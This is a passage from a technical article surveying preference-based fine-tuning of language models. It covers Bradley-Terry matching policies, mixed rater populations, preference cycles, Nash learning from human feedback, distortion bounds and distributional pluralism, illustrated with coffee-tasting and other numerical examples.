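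The entropy bonus has the same weakness, because the entropy of a density changes with the coordinates. Adding it to the reward therefore gives one optimum for $x$ and another for $u$. The KL penalty doesn't depend on coordinates, because changing from $x$ to $u$ multiplies the densities of the policy and the reference policy by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ratio to train fast generators of images and protein structures whose output probabilities cannot be computed directly. It estimates the density around an output by sampling from the generator and measuring how many samples land nearby. It measures distance in the feature space of a separate, pretrained network, because distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what an image shows, and rotating a protein changes all its coordinates but not its shape. This works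 like a soft version of grouping by meaning, since outputs with the same features count as the same output.

The target is the same as DPO's. In a one-dimensional test with a known correct answer, four types of generator came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of that answer. For images, the researchers report that results changed little when they used other feature networks.

### What a reference policy does well

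Weighting responses by a reference policy solves several of these problems without anyone having to list or group them. The total weight on all wordings of an answer is the probability that the reference model assigns to that answer, no matter how many wordings there are. Likewise, all thousand-word responses share the model's probability of writing at that length. Meaningless texts get almost no weight, which protects against the gibberish that the plain entropy bonus produced. If an answer's wordings differ in strength, the answer's overall strength is their average, weighted by how often the model uses each one.

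This protection requires the reference probability to enter the target with an exponent of exactly 1, as it does in RLHF and DPO for every $\beta$. The mixed objectives that combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus have a smaller exponent. When both terms have weight 0.5, the target is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,s_y$, and splitting A into two wordings raises its share from 60% to 68%. Xiao and colleagues' conditional variant drops the reference weights among meaningful responses, so if both wordings pass the threshold, A's share is 75% again.

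The drawback is the bias described earlier: the reference policy weights the answers as well as the wordings. A developer could keep only the useful part. Let $z(y)$ be the answer that text $y$ expresses, let $\nu(z)$ be the Bradley-Terry policy over answers, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid z)$ be the reference policy's choice of wording once it has settled on answer $z$. Then

$$\pi(y) = \nu(z(y))\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid z(y))$$

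gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whatever the reference policy's favourite answer and however many wordings each answer has.

### Targets defined over answers

Training towards such a policy is hard because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the texts that lead to it. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, address this for reasoning models, which write out their working before a final answer. Their objective is a loss on the distribution of final answers plus a KL penalty on the whole text. They rewrite it as a game between the policy and a target distribution $q$ over answers. For a fixed $q$, the best policy is

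$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(z(y))$$

A developer trains it by sampling texts, extracting their answers and using $\log q(z(y))$ as the reward, which avoids computing the sum.

Setting $q$ to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 does not give the Bradley-Terry policy over answers, because the reference policy's probabilities still affect the result. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the resulting probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. To get 60%, 30% and 10%, $q$ must be about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04.

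The framework allows any convex loss on the answers, so a developer could reward the entropy of the answers instead of the entropy of the texts. With rewards and entropy both at full weight and a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimum gives the three answers probabilities of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.12. These probabilities are close to those of the Bradley-Terry policy and do not depend on the number of wordings.

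Mohri and colleagues tested the method for a different purpose. They rewarded three small language models for giving consistent answers, without telling them which answers were correct, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. This is evidence that training on answers is practical, although software can extract a final answer from the solution to a mathematics problem but not from a letter of apology. For open-ended questions, they compare answers in pairs instead of requiring an exact match.

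*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a response set small enough to list. Its agents navigate simple worlds or shop on a simulated website. At selected points in a successful run, a stronger model proposes alternative actions and plays each one to the end. The target covers only the successful branches and gives each one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ all successful branches are equally likely, and at $\alpha = 1$ they keep the reference policy's odds. At the paper's usual setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a 90/10 split between two branches under the reference policy becomes 75/25.

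Alternatives must lead to different actions, so rewording the same action does not add a branch. The method achieved the best combination of success and variety among the training methods that Ko and colleagues compared across three benchmarks. But the stronger model determines which branches exist, so the target excludes any strategy that model never proposes.

A related change works on single words. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) trains a model to predict any suitable synonym of the next word, by replacing that word's probability in the loss with the total probability of all its synonyms. The same sum would fit into the comparison loss. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the loss could be

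$$-\log \frac{\pi(A_1) + \pi(A_2)}{\pi(A_1) + \pi(A_2) + \pi(B)}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two wordings of A. With similar terms for the other pairs, the optimum gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and leaves the split between the wordings open. For whole responses, though, a developer would have to find enough of the wordings to estimate each sum, and a long answer has more than anyone can list.

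## Mixed populations and cyclic preferences

Pooled comparisons can fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and still lead to a policy that suits none of the raters. Suppose half the judges at a tasting give hot, lukewarm and iced coffee strengths of 90, 9 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 9 and 90. Every judge would choose lukewarm coffee from the full menu only 9% of the time. The developer sees only the last column of this table:

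| Comparison | Judges who like hot | Judges who like iced | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot against lukewarm | 90.9% | 10.0% | 50.5% |
| Hot against iced | 98.9% | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| Lukewarm against iced | 90.0% | 9.1% | 49.5% |

Strengths of 111 for hot coffee, 109 for lukewarm and 111 for iced reproduce the pooled frequencies exactly, so the Bradley-Terry policy gives lukewarm coffee a probability of 33%. Averaging the two groups' own distributions gives 45.5% hot, 9% lukewarm and 45.5% iced.

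The two answers differ because one averages the groups' choices and the other averages their distributions. A single judge with strengths of 45.5, 9 and 45.5 would prefer hot to lukewarm 83% of the time. The two groups together do so only half the time, because people who like iced coffee would rather have it lukewarm than hot. Lukewarm also gets half the votes against iced, because people who like hot coffee prefer lukewarm to iced.

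How often the policy serves lukewarm coffee hardly depends on how rarely each group would choose it. Suppose one group's strengths for the three drinks were 10,000, 100 and 1, with lukewarm coffee at 100, and the other group's were the reverse. Each group would choose lukewarm coffee 1% of the time, but every pooled comparison would be exactly even, and the policy would still serve it a third of the time. If its strength in the original example were 12 instead of 9, it would win 52% of comparisons against each of the other drinks, and the greedy policy would serve only lukewarm coffee.

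With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Zermelo and note that Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Some developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair before fitting. This discards the preference frequencies that a matching policy needs, and the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

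*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows Borda scores, and that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average of users' rewards. Knowing that average would not help here, because averaging the two groups' rewards gives strengths of about 9.5, 9 and 9.5, and a policy that serves lukewarm coffee 32% of the time. To reduce that to 9%, the developer has to average their distributions instead, which requires knowing each group's preferences separately.

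### Simulated annotators with opposite tastes

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a similar case by splitting their earlier two-peaked annotator into two people. One likes iced coffee, at about −2.5 on a temperature scale from −10 to 10, and the other likes hot coffee, at about 2.5. The simulation picked the first annotator for 40% of comparisons and the second for 60%, without recording which one made each comparison. A model trained as if there were one annotator missed both peaks and generated lukewarm temperatures between them.

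Under the assumed distributions, a single annotator with both peaks would choose a temperature of 0 over −2.5 in 2% of comparisons, and over 2.5 in 4%. For the two separate annotators, these figures are 60% and 43%, because each strongly prefers 0 to the other's favourite temperature.

The same thing happened with text. Synthetic annotators used the length-normalised rule to compare sentences from a language model trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text. In one dataset, each choice came from a randomly picked member of the pair of annotators described earlier, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones. In the other dataset, a single annotator favoured both short and long sentences. The model trained on the single annotator's choices produced mostly short and long sentences, as it should. The model trained on the mixture produced medium-length sentences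 far more often than either annotator's own model did.

If the data record who made each choice, a developer can fit a separate model to each annotator or group. In the coffee example, this would recover strengths of 90, 9 and 1 for one half and 1, 9 and 90 for the other. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the model annotator identities, or traits such as age and location that predict people's tastes, but they did not test either.

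They did test a method that doesn't need to know which annotator made each comparison. It trains two nearly identical copies of the model together, and each copy accounts for a share of the comparisons through its own Bradley-Terry formula. In the temperature simulation, the copies separated and recovered both annotators' distributions. This was possible because the pooled choices don't fit a single set of strengths. The odds around the cycle of −2.5, 0 and 2.5 multiply to 1.35, whereas a single set of strengths would give 1. In the three-drink example they multiply to exactly 1, so the pooled data contain no evidence of a second group. The method also requires knowing the number of groups in advance, and it failed in the sentence experiment.

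### Finding out why raters disagree

When judges split evenly between two drinks, each judge may waver, half may firmly prefer each drink, or none may have a preference but all had to answer anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish these cases. The ambiguity remains when one side is ahead. If two thirds of choices favour A over B, up to two thirds of all answers could be coin tosses by people with no preference.

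Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from wavering. Code a choice as +1 or −1 and let $\tau$ be the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the probability that two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that one person gives two different answers. For hot against lukewarm coffee, two judges from the pooled population disagree 50% of the time, but one judge asked twice changes sides only 17% of the time. If every judge were indifferent, both figures would be 50%. A "no preference" button measures the remaining case directly.

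In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, only data with both repeated questions and a "no preference" option reliably distinguished all three cases. The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. The method also needs many answers to each question, whereas preference datasets for language models rarely include the same pair twice.

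Repeated questions show that judges disagree, but not which preferences the same judges hold. A developer could learn more by asking judges to choose from all three drinks at once. If each group follows Luce's axiom, the judges will pick lukewarm coffee 9% of the time, which rules out the pooled fit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way choices can fail to distinguish subpopulations and that developers need richer feedback.

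### Cycles

Other mixtures produce pooled frequencies that no strengths can fit. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. The odds around it multiply to 8, so it violates the cycle condition. A fit would also require A to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A, which is impossible.

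If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same strength. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. Each response here beats one rival 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3 of the time, so its average is 1/2, which is also what equal strengths predict. No other strengths fit as well, because the loss is convex and has only one minimum, apart from the usual free constant. The fitted policy produces each response a third of the time, so the odds between any two are 1 to 1, while the raters' odds are 2 to 1.

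A larger reward model cannot fix this. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. The sum is zero for Bradley-Terry preferences and 2.08 for this cycle. They define the "triangle-curl" as the average squared sum over randomly drawn triples. Their bound on DPO's excess loss has one term that shrinks as the network grows and another, from the triangle-curl, that does not. Under further assumptions that keep preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, they also prove that the excess loss cannot fall below a level proportional to the triangle-curl. In the example, the best Bradley-Terry fit has an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for the true frequencies.

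Preferences can have a positive triangle-curl without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example where raters preferred A to B and B to C but were evenly split between A and C.

How often real preferences form cycles is uncertain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the pool of annotators grows, but this cannot hold for every set of responses. If each annotator ranks three responses completely at random, the chance levels off at about 9% as annotators are added. Cycles become likely when there are also many responses. Nearly all real raters prefer a sensible answer to gibberish, so they do not rank at random, and these calculations are little help in estimating how often a particular prompt has a cycle among its good answers.

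### Which pairs raters compared

When strengths fit the true frequencies, it doesn't matter how often raters compare each pair, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. In a cycle, it can determine the result. Fitting minimises an average KL divergence, as noted earlier, and Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair's weight in that average is its share of the comparisons. The fit therefore sacrifices accuracy on rarely compared pairs. For the two-to-one cycle:

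| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Fitted policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |

In the last row, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit the data perfectly. But they predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when C actually wins two comparisons in three. Leaving out A–B instead would put B first, and leaving out B–C would put C first. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore make any of the three responses the favourite, even with the same raters.

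Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for when comparison data fit the model. Let $P(y, y')$ be the probability that a record in the dataset has $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser, for a fixed prompt. Strengths exist exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that raters compared, and $h$ then gives the strengths. Drawing winners and losers independently from two generators always satisfies this, as described earlier. The converse also holds, in the sense that two such generators can reproduce any Bradley-Terry frequencies. For strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the winners could come from a generator with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the losers from a uniform one. No pair of independent generators can reproduce the cycle.

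The researchers suggest checking for independence as a diagnostic. If someone wrote each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are far from independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data. Such dependence is only a warning sign. By the theorem, some independent pair of generators reproduces the frequencies, but the developer need not have collected the data that way. Raters can follow the formula perfectly even when they compare closely related responses. Testing for independence is also hard when the responses are long texts.

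In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry frequencies so that no strengths fitted them but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target with both sets of frequencies, but the predicted frequencies remained less accurate for the altered set. Their average error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for the original set.

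### Preference games

A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner can represent a cycle, because it does not give each response a score of its own. It doesn't determine what to generate, though. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, answers this with the two-player game described earlier. It looks for the policy with the best win rate against its worst opponent:

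$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

A solution is called a Nash solution, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. Here are the results for five populations, with fits based on equally frequent comparisons:

| Population | Bradley-Terry fit | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths 6, 3 and 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Two-to-one cycle | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
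| Uneven cycle: A beats B 67%, B beats C 75%, C beats A 60% | 36%, 37%, 27% | 48%, 19%, 32% |
| 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A | 38%, 51%, 11% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Hot, lukewarm and iced, with lukewarm's strength raised to 12 | 32%, 35%, 32% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

In the uneven cycle, B is the most common response under one method and the least common under the other. The Nash solution does not reproduce the raters' odds either, since it gives A more often than C although 60% of raters prefer C to A. Each response's probability depends on the raters' preference between the other two, because the probabilities must be set so that no response is preferred to the mixture more than half the time.

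In the fourth population, a majority prefers A to each rival, so the game always selects A, while the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first because nobody ranks B last. The last row shows that games do not solve the problem of mixed tastes, because lukewarm coffee narrowly wins both its contests and the game then selects it for everyone.

Shi and colleagues ask what a developer can gain by replacing the frequency $P$ in the game with some other payoff $\Psi(P)$. One of their criteria is Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group in a majority of comparisons. A method is Smith consistent if its solutions use only responses from this set. Assuming that no two responses tie exactly and that $\Psi$ is continuous at 1/2, they prove that the game is Smith consistent if and only if

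$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

The first condition makes the game symmetric between the players, and the second makes losing a majority worse than a tie. The ordinary win rate and the logarithm of the odds both satisfy these conditions. Using the logarithm turns the game into reward maximisation when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But some preference models in use can break the first condition, because the frequencies they give for a pair of responses, one for each order, do not add up to 1.

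Smith consistency preserves some variety, since a solution must mix responses when the Smith set has more than one member. It also excludes every response outside the set. Suppose the two-to-one cycle gains a response D that each of the others beats 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit produces D 3.6% of the time, which is correctly one-ninth as often as it produces each of the others, while the Nash solution never produces D.

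The earlier result that no learnable payoff guarantees exact matching rests on specific assumptions. Shi and colleagues note that nobody knows how to define a matching policy for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, so they take any target policy $\pi^*$ that gives every response a positive probability. They then make two assumptions about the payoffs:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant that depends on neither the target nor the number of responses.
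- When they give different responses $i$ and $j$, the payoff is $f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$, where $f$ is a smooth function that also depends on neither.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer could learn payoffs based on the ratio $\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j$, because the ratio can be inferred from comparisons. According to the theorem, no rule for setting payoffs from this ratio makes $\pi^*$ the unique Nash solution for every possible target.

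The result fails if the payoffs may depend on the number of responses, $n$. A developer could set the payoff to $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$ for different responses and $n-1$ for identical ones. For A, B and C, with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first player's average payoff when the opponent gives A is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0$$

It is also zero against B and C, so the opponent cannot gain by switching. For a language model, $n$ is very large, and the players would almost never receive the compensating payoff for producing the same text.

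The theorem covers only games whose payoffs come from pairs of responses. When strengths exist, adding the first player's entropy to the game with log-odds payoffs gives the Bradley-Terry policy. This is because the objective becomes the entropy-regularised reward that Xiao and colleagues derived, minus a term that depends only on the opponent. A developer who wants exact matching therefore has to add the entropy to the objective.

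### Average utility and guarantees for groups

Another way to judge a method for mixed populations is by how satisfied users are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes Bradley-Terry choices with rewards equal to $\kappa$ times utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method finds, so the best possible distortion is 1.

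Comparisons can mislead here because a strong preference and a moderate one both win at most every time. With $\kappa = 4$, suppose 10% of users give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the rest find B better by 0.054. The pooled choice is even, although A has the higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

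$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This bound is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$. At $\kappa = 4$, a user chooses the best possible response over the worst 98% of the time. With unlimited data, the Nash method achieves the bound even when its policy has to stay close to a reference policy. The worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $\kappa$ without this constraint on the policy, and can grow exponentially in $\kappa$ with it. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee does not cover matching frequencies, which the Nash method gives up.

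Average utility also barely distinguishes the lukewarm coffee from the other drinks. If utility is proportional to reward, each drink in the original example has an average utility between 0.49 and 0.50, and the pooled Bradley-Terry policy is less than 1% below the best policy that treats everyone alike. Serving each judge their favourite would double the average, but the developer would need to know which group each judge belongs to.

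In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information. The developer lists the groups in advance, such as users over 50 or users who work from home, and the system has a record of each user's memberships. Training a separate policy for each group fails when groups overlap, since a person in several groups can receive only one policy. Training one for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies.

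Their algorithm keeps one candidate policy and one weight per group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of the candidates from that user's groups, observes one comparison, and updates those groups' candidates and weights. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no fixed policy that stays close enough to the reference policy is much preferred to the final policy, on average, within any listed group. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds for each group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the limit on distance from the reference policy allows a policy to give that response every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

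To test the algorithm, the researchers used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured distortion for six overlapping groups, using the ratings as utilities:

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee ratings | Worst-group distortion, synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
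| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The synthetic ratings came from a language model that played 16 personas and judged six answers to why the sky is blue. In the coffee study, serving the four coffees at random did almost as well for the worst-off group as the new algorithm. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which they then set aside. In these comparisons the higher-rated option always won, but the new algorithm kept its advantage over the Nash method when they added Bradley-Terry noise.

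The algorithm did better in these tests than its guarantee requires. With about 3,000 people and 95% confidence, a rival policy could win by a margin of up to 0.85 across the whole population without violating the bound, where 1 means winning every comparison. The bound is weaker for smaller groups, and no separate bound covers people whose tastes do not match any listed group.

The group-conditioned policy does not match frequencies within groups either. In the three-drink example, with no limit on distance from the reference policy, it would learn to serve only hot coffee to people who like it, whereas a Bradley-Terry policy fitted to that group would serve hot coffee 90% of the time. A developer who knows the groups could fit a separate Bradley-Terry policy to each, which would reproduce that group's choices if its members share the same strengths.

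## Arguments for and against matching preferences

The case for the Bradley-Terry policy combines three claims:

- Pairwise frequencies record real differences in what people want.
- A model that serves many people should reflect those differences.
- Sampling responses in proportion to their strengths does so.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right choice may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A greedy policy recommends the vegan dish whether 51% or 90% of customers prefer it. But a single sample from a matching policy gives little more information about the split. The chain would have to ask many times and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate the split, which even a greedy policy could do in one answer. Matching is more useful for recommending dishes to individual diners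 than for telling a manager how customers' preferences are divided.

### Taste, error and indifference

Raters who disagree may want different things, or some of them may be wrong. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and 30% prefer one that names Sydney. The matching policy wrongly names Sydney 30% of the time, while the greedy policy always names Canberra. When a question has a correct answer and most raters choose it, the majority's choice is the better estimate of what raters want.

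Psychologists have long studied people who match frequencies when they would do better to pick the likelier option. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, describe a choice between two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time. Someone who presses each button as often as it pays out wins only

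$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

or 58% of the time. In their experiment, people earned money by picking shapes with similar odds. In the first 60 of 240 trials, they picked the better shape about 70% of the time, but they picked it more often as the trials went on, especially when there were three shapes instead of two. Guinea baboons tended to settle on the better shape.

People may match probabilities because they look for patterns in random sequences. They match less when told that the sequence is random. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* instead attributes matching to continued experimentation and the influence of recent outcomes. On either account, people match because of how they learn, not because they value variety. If raters do something similar when they compare responses, a frequency of 70% may mean only that each rater is 70% sure which response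 is better.

This objection is weak on questions of taste. A person who prefers tea to coffee has made no mistake, and Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only where a prompt has no single correct answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how much disagreement is of this kind, using two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a cause in about 40% of them. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Errors in the responses were a cause in 14% of disagreements in one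 dataset and 24% in the other.

The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, but they suggest that taste explains more disagreement than error does. Differences in taste don't always require a model to match preferences, though. About a fifth of the disagreements came from ambiguous prompts, and a model could handle those by asking what the user meant.

Some raters may have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In one dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Comparisons may be more consistent than scores, but they also vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people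 who repeated 75 comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight. People who each had an 80% chance of choosing one side, independently each time, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. But they worry that answers from people with no preference look the same as answers from people with a weak one. If 60% of annotators prefer A and the other 40% toss a coin, the matching policy gives B 20% of the time, even though no annotator prefers B.

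A reward model can fail to capture real differences in annotators' preferences. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry reward models predicted about as clear a winner for pairs that divided the annotators as for pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's choice. A policy that matches such a reward model gives minority preferences too little weight.

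### Distributional pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) coined the term "distributionally pluralistic" for a model that is as likely to give each response to a prompt as a given group of people is. In an example from *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), if 70% of a population holds an opinion, such a model expresses it 70% of the time.

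The Bradley-Terry policy meets this definition only under further assumptions. Pairwise frequencies do not determine how many people like each response best, and people may prefer to read answers they would never give themselves.

Distributional pluralism makes the most sense when someone wants the distribution itself, such as a researcher who pilots a survey on a model and needs minority answers to appear at realistic rates. For a general assistant, the developer must first decide which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often people give each answer, and that randomness is unwelcome in settings such as customer support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can match a whole population's distribution while misrepresenting particular groups within it, as happened with the pooled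 coffee judgments.

### Rare but harmful responses

A more serious objection is that some responses are unpopular because they are harmful. Suppose raters prefer a good response to a dangerous one 99 times in 100. If these are the only two responses, the matching policy gives the dangerous one 1% of the time. If there were instead a hundred different dangerous responses, each losing to the good one by 99 to 1, about half of the model's output would be dangerous.

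One remedy is a filter that restricts the model to a range of reasonable answers, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest for proportional models. If the filter removes a response completely, the remaining ones keep their relative odds, so the policy still matches preferences among the responses the developer allows. In the two-response example, a filter that misses one in a hundred dangerous responses would let through about 100 per million samples.

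The filter needs a separate standard of harm because comparisons alone can't distinguish the dangerous response from a harmless dish that one diner in a hundred prefers. Both have the same odds. Human ratings of harm could provide that standard, but the result depends on whose ratings count. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts least consistently, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. This does not prove that they were better judges, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent.

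The other remedy is to raise the strengths to a power above 1. The table shows what this does to the less popular response in three separate pairs:

| Power $t$ | Preferred by 1% | Preferred by 10% | Preferred by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 per million | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 102 per million | 1.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 per million | 0.14% | 11% |

Cubing the strengths nearly eliminates the dangerous response, but it also reduces a harmless taste shared by one person in ten to about one in 700 samples. A filter can remove the dangerous response and leave the harmless taste alone, so it works better when the developer can recognise the harm.

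### One user and one sample

Matching preserves variety across many conversations, but each user usually sees only one response. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer and 30% want a long one. A model that matches these shares satisfies a randomly chosen user 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always answers briefly does so 70% of the time.

The usual argument for matching is that the greedy model never satisfies people who want long answers. However, matching still favors people who want short answers, who get them 70% of the time, while people who want long answers get them 30% of the time. An even split would give everyone a 50% chance of getting the length they want.

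A model that knew each user's taste could satisfy every user. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can adopt a given perspective or set of values on request, and they list personalisation as one use. The simplest way to learn a user's taste is to ask them. Guessing it from a description of them is much less reliable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead to stereotypes.

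Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested this kind of guessing by having three families of open-weight models imitate 1,991 Chilean adults, each of whom had made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models chose the same proposal as the person they were imitating in 51% to 57% of cases, where chance is 50%. On a smaller set of choices held back for testing, the models used for the main follow-up experiments reached 53% to 61%. A Bradley-Terry model that used only each proposal's popularity reached 68%. Adding age, sex and similar details about each person raised this to 69%.

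The simulated people were also too alike. On a two-dimensional map that placed people by their choices, the simulated populations of Chile, France and Brazil had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real ones. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. The models were playing assigned characters, so these results do not measure how varied their ordinary answers are. The results do suggest that personalising answers from a short description would often miss what the person wants.

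### Several samples and a choice

Variety becomes more useful when a user sees several responses and picks one. For the population above, two independent samples from the matching policy include the length the user wants 79% of the time, and four samples include it 92% of the time. The greedy policy stays at 70% because it produces the same response each time.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove a general result about this setting. A model draws $k$ independent samples from a policy $\pi_k$, and a user picks the best. Write $\pi_k^{\otimes k}$ for this set of samples and $\mu$ for any rival policy that gives one response. For every $k$, there is a policy $\pi_k$ for which

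$$\min_{\mu}\; P\bigl(\pi_k^{\otimes k} \succeq \mu\bigr) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The user therefore has at least a 2/3 chance of liking the best of two samples at least as much as any rival's response, and at least a 90% chance with the best of nine. No method can guarantee a higher chance for every population.

The theorem assumes finitely many prompts and responses, and that users reliably pick the response they prefer. It also places three conditions on the population's preferences:

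- For any two sets of responses, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second and the probability that the second is strictly better add up to 1.
- The best of $k$ samples from a policy is at least as good as one more sample from the same policy with a probability of at least $k/(k+1)$.
- The probability that a combined set beats a rival set is no more than the sum of the probabilities for its two parts.

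These conditions hold if every user has a fixed ranking, or if every user follows the Plackett-Luce model with their own strengths.

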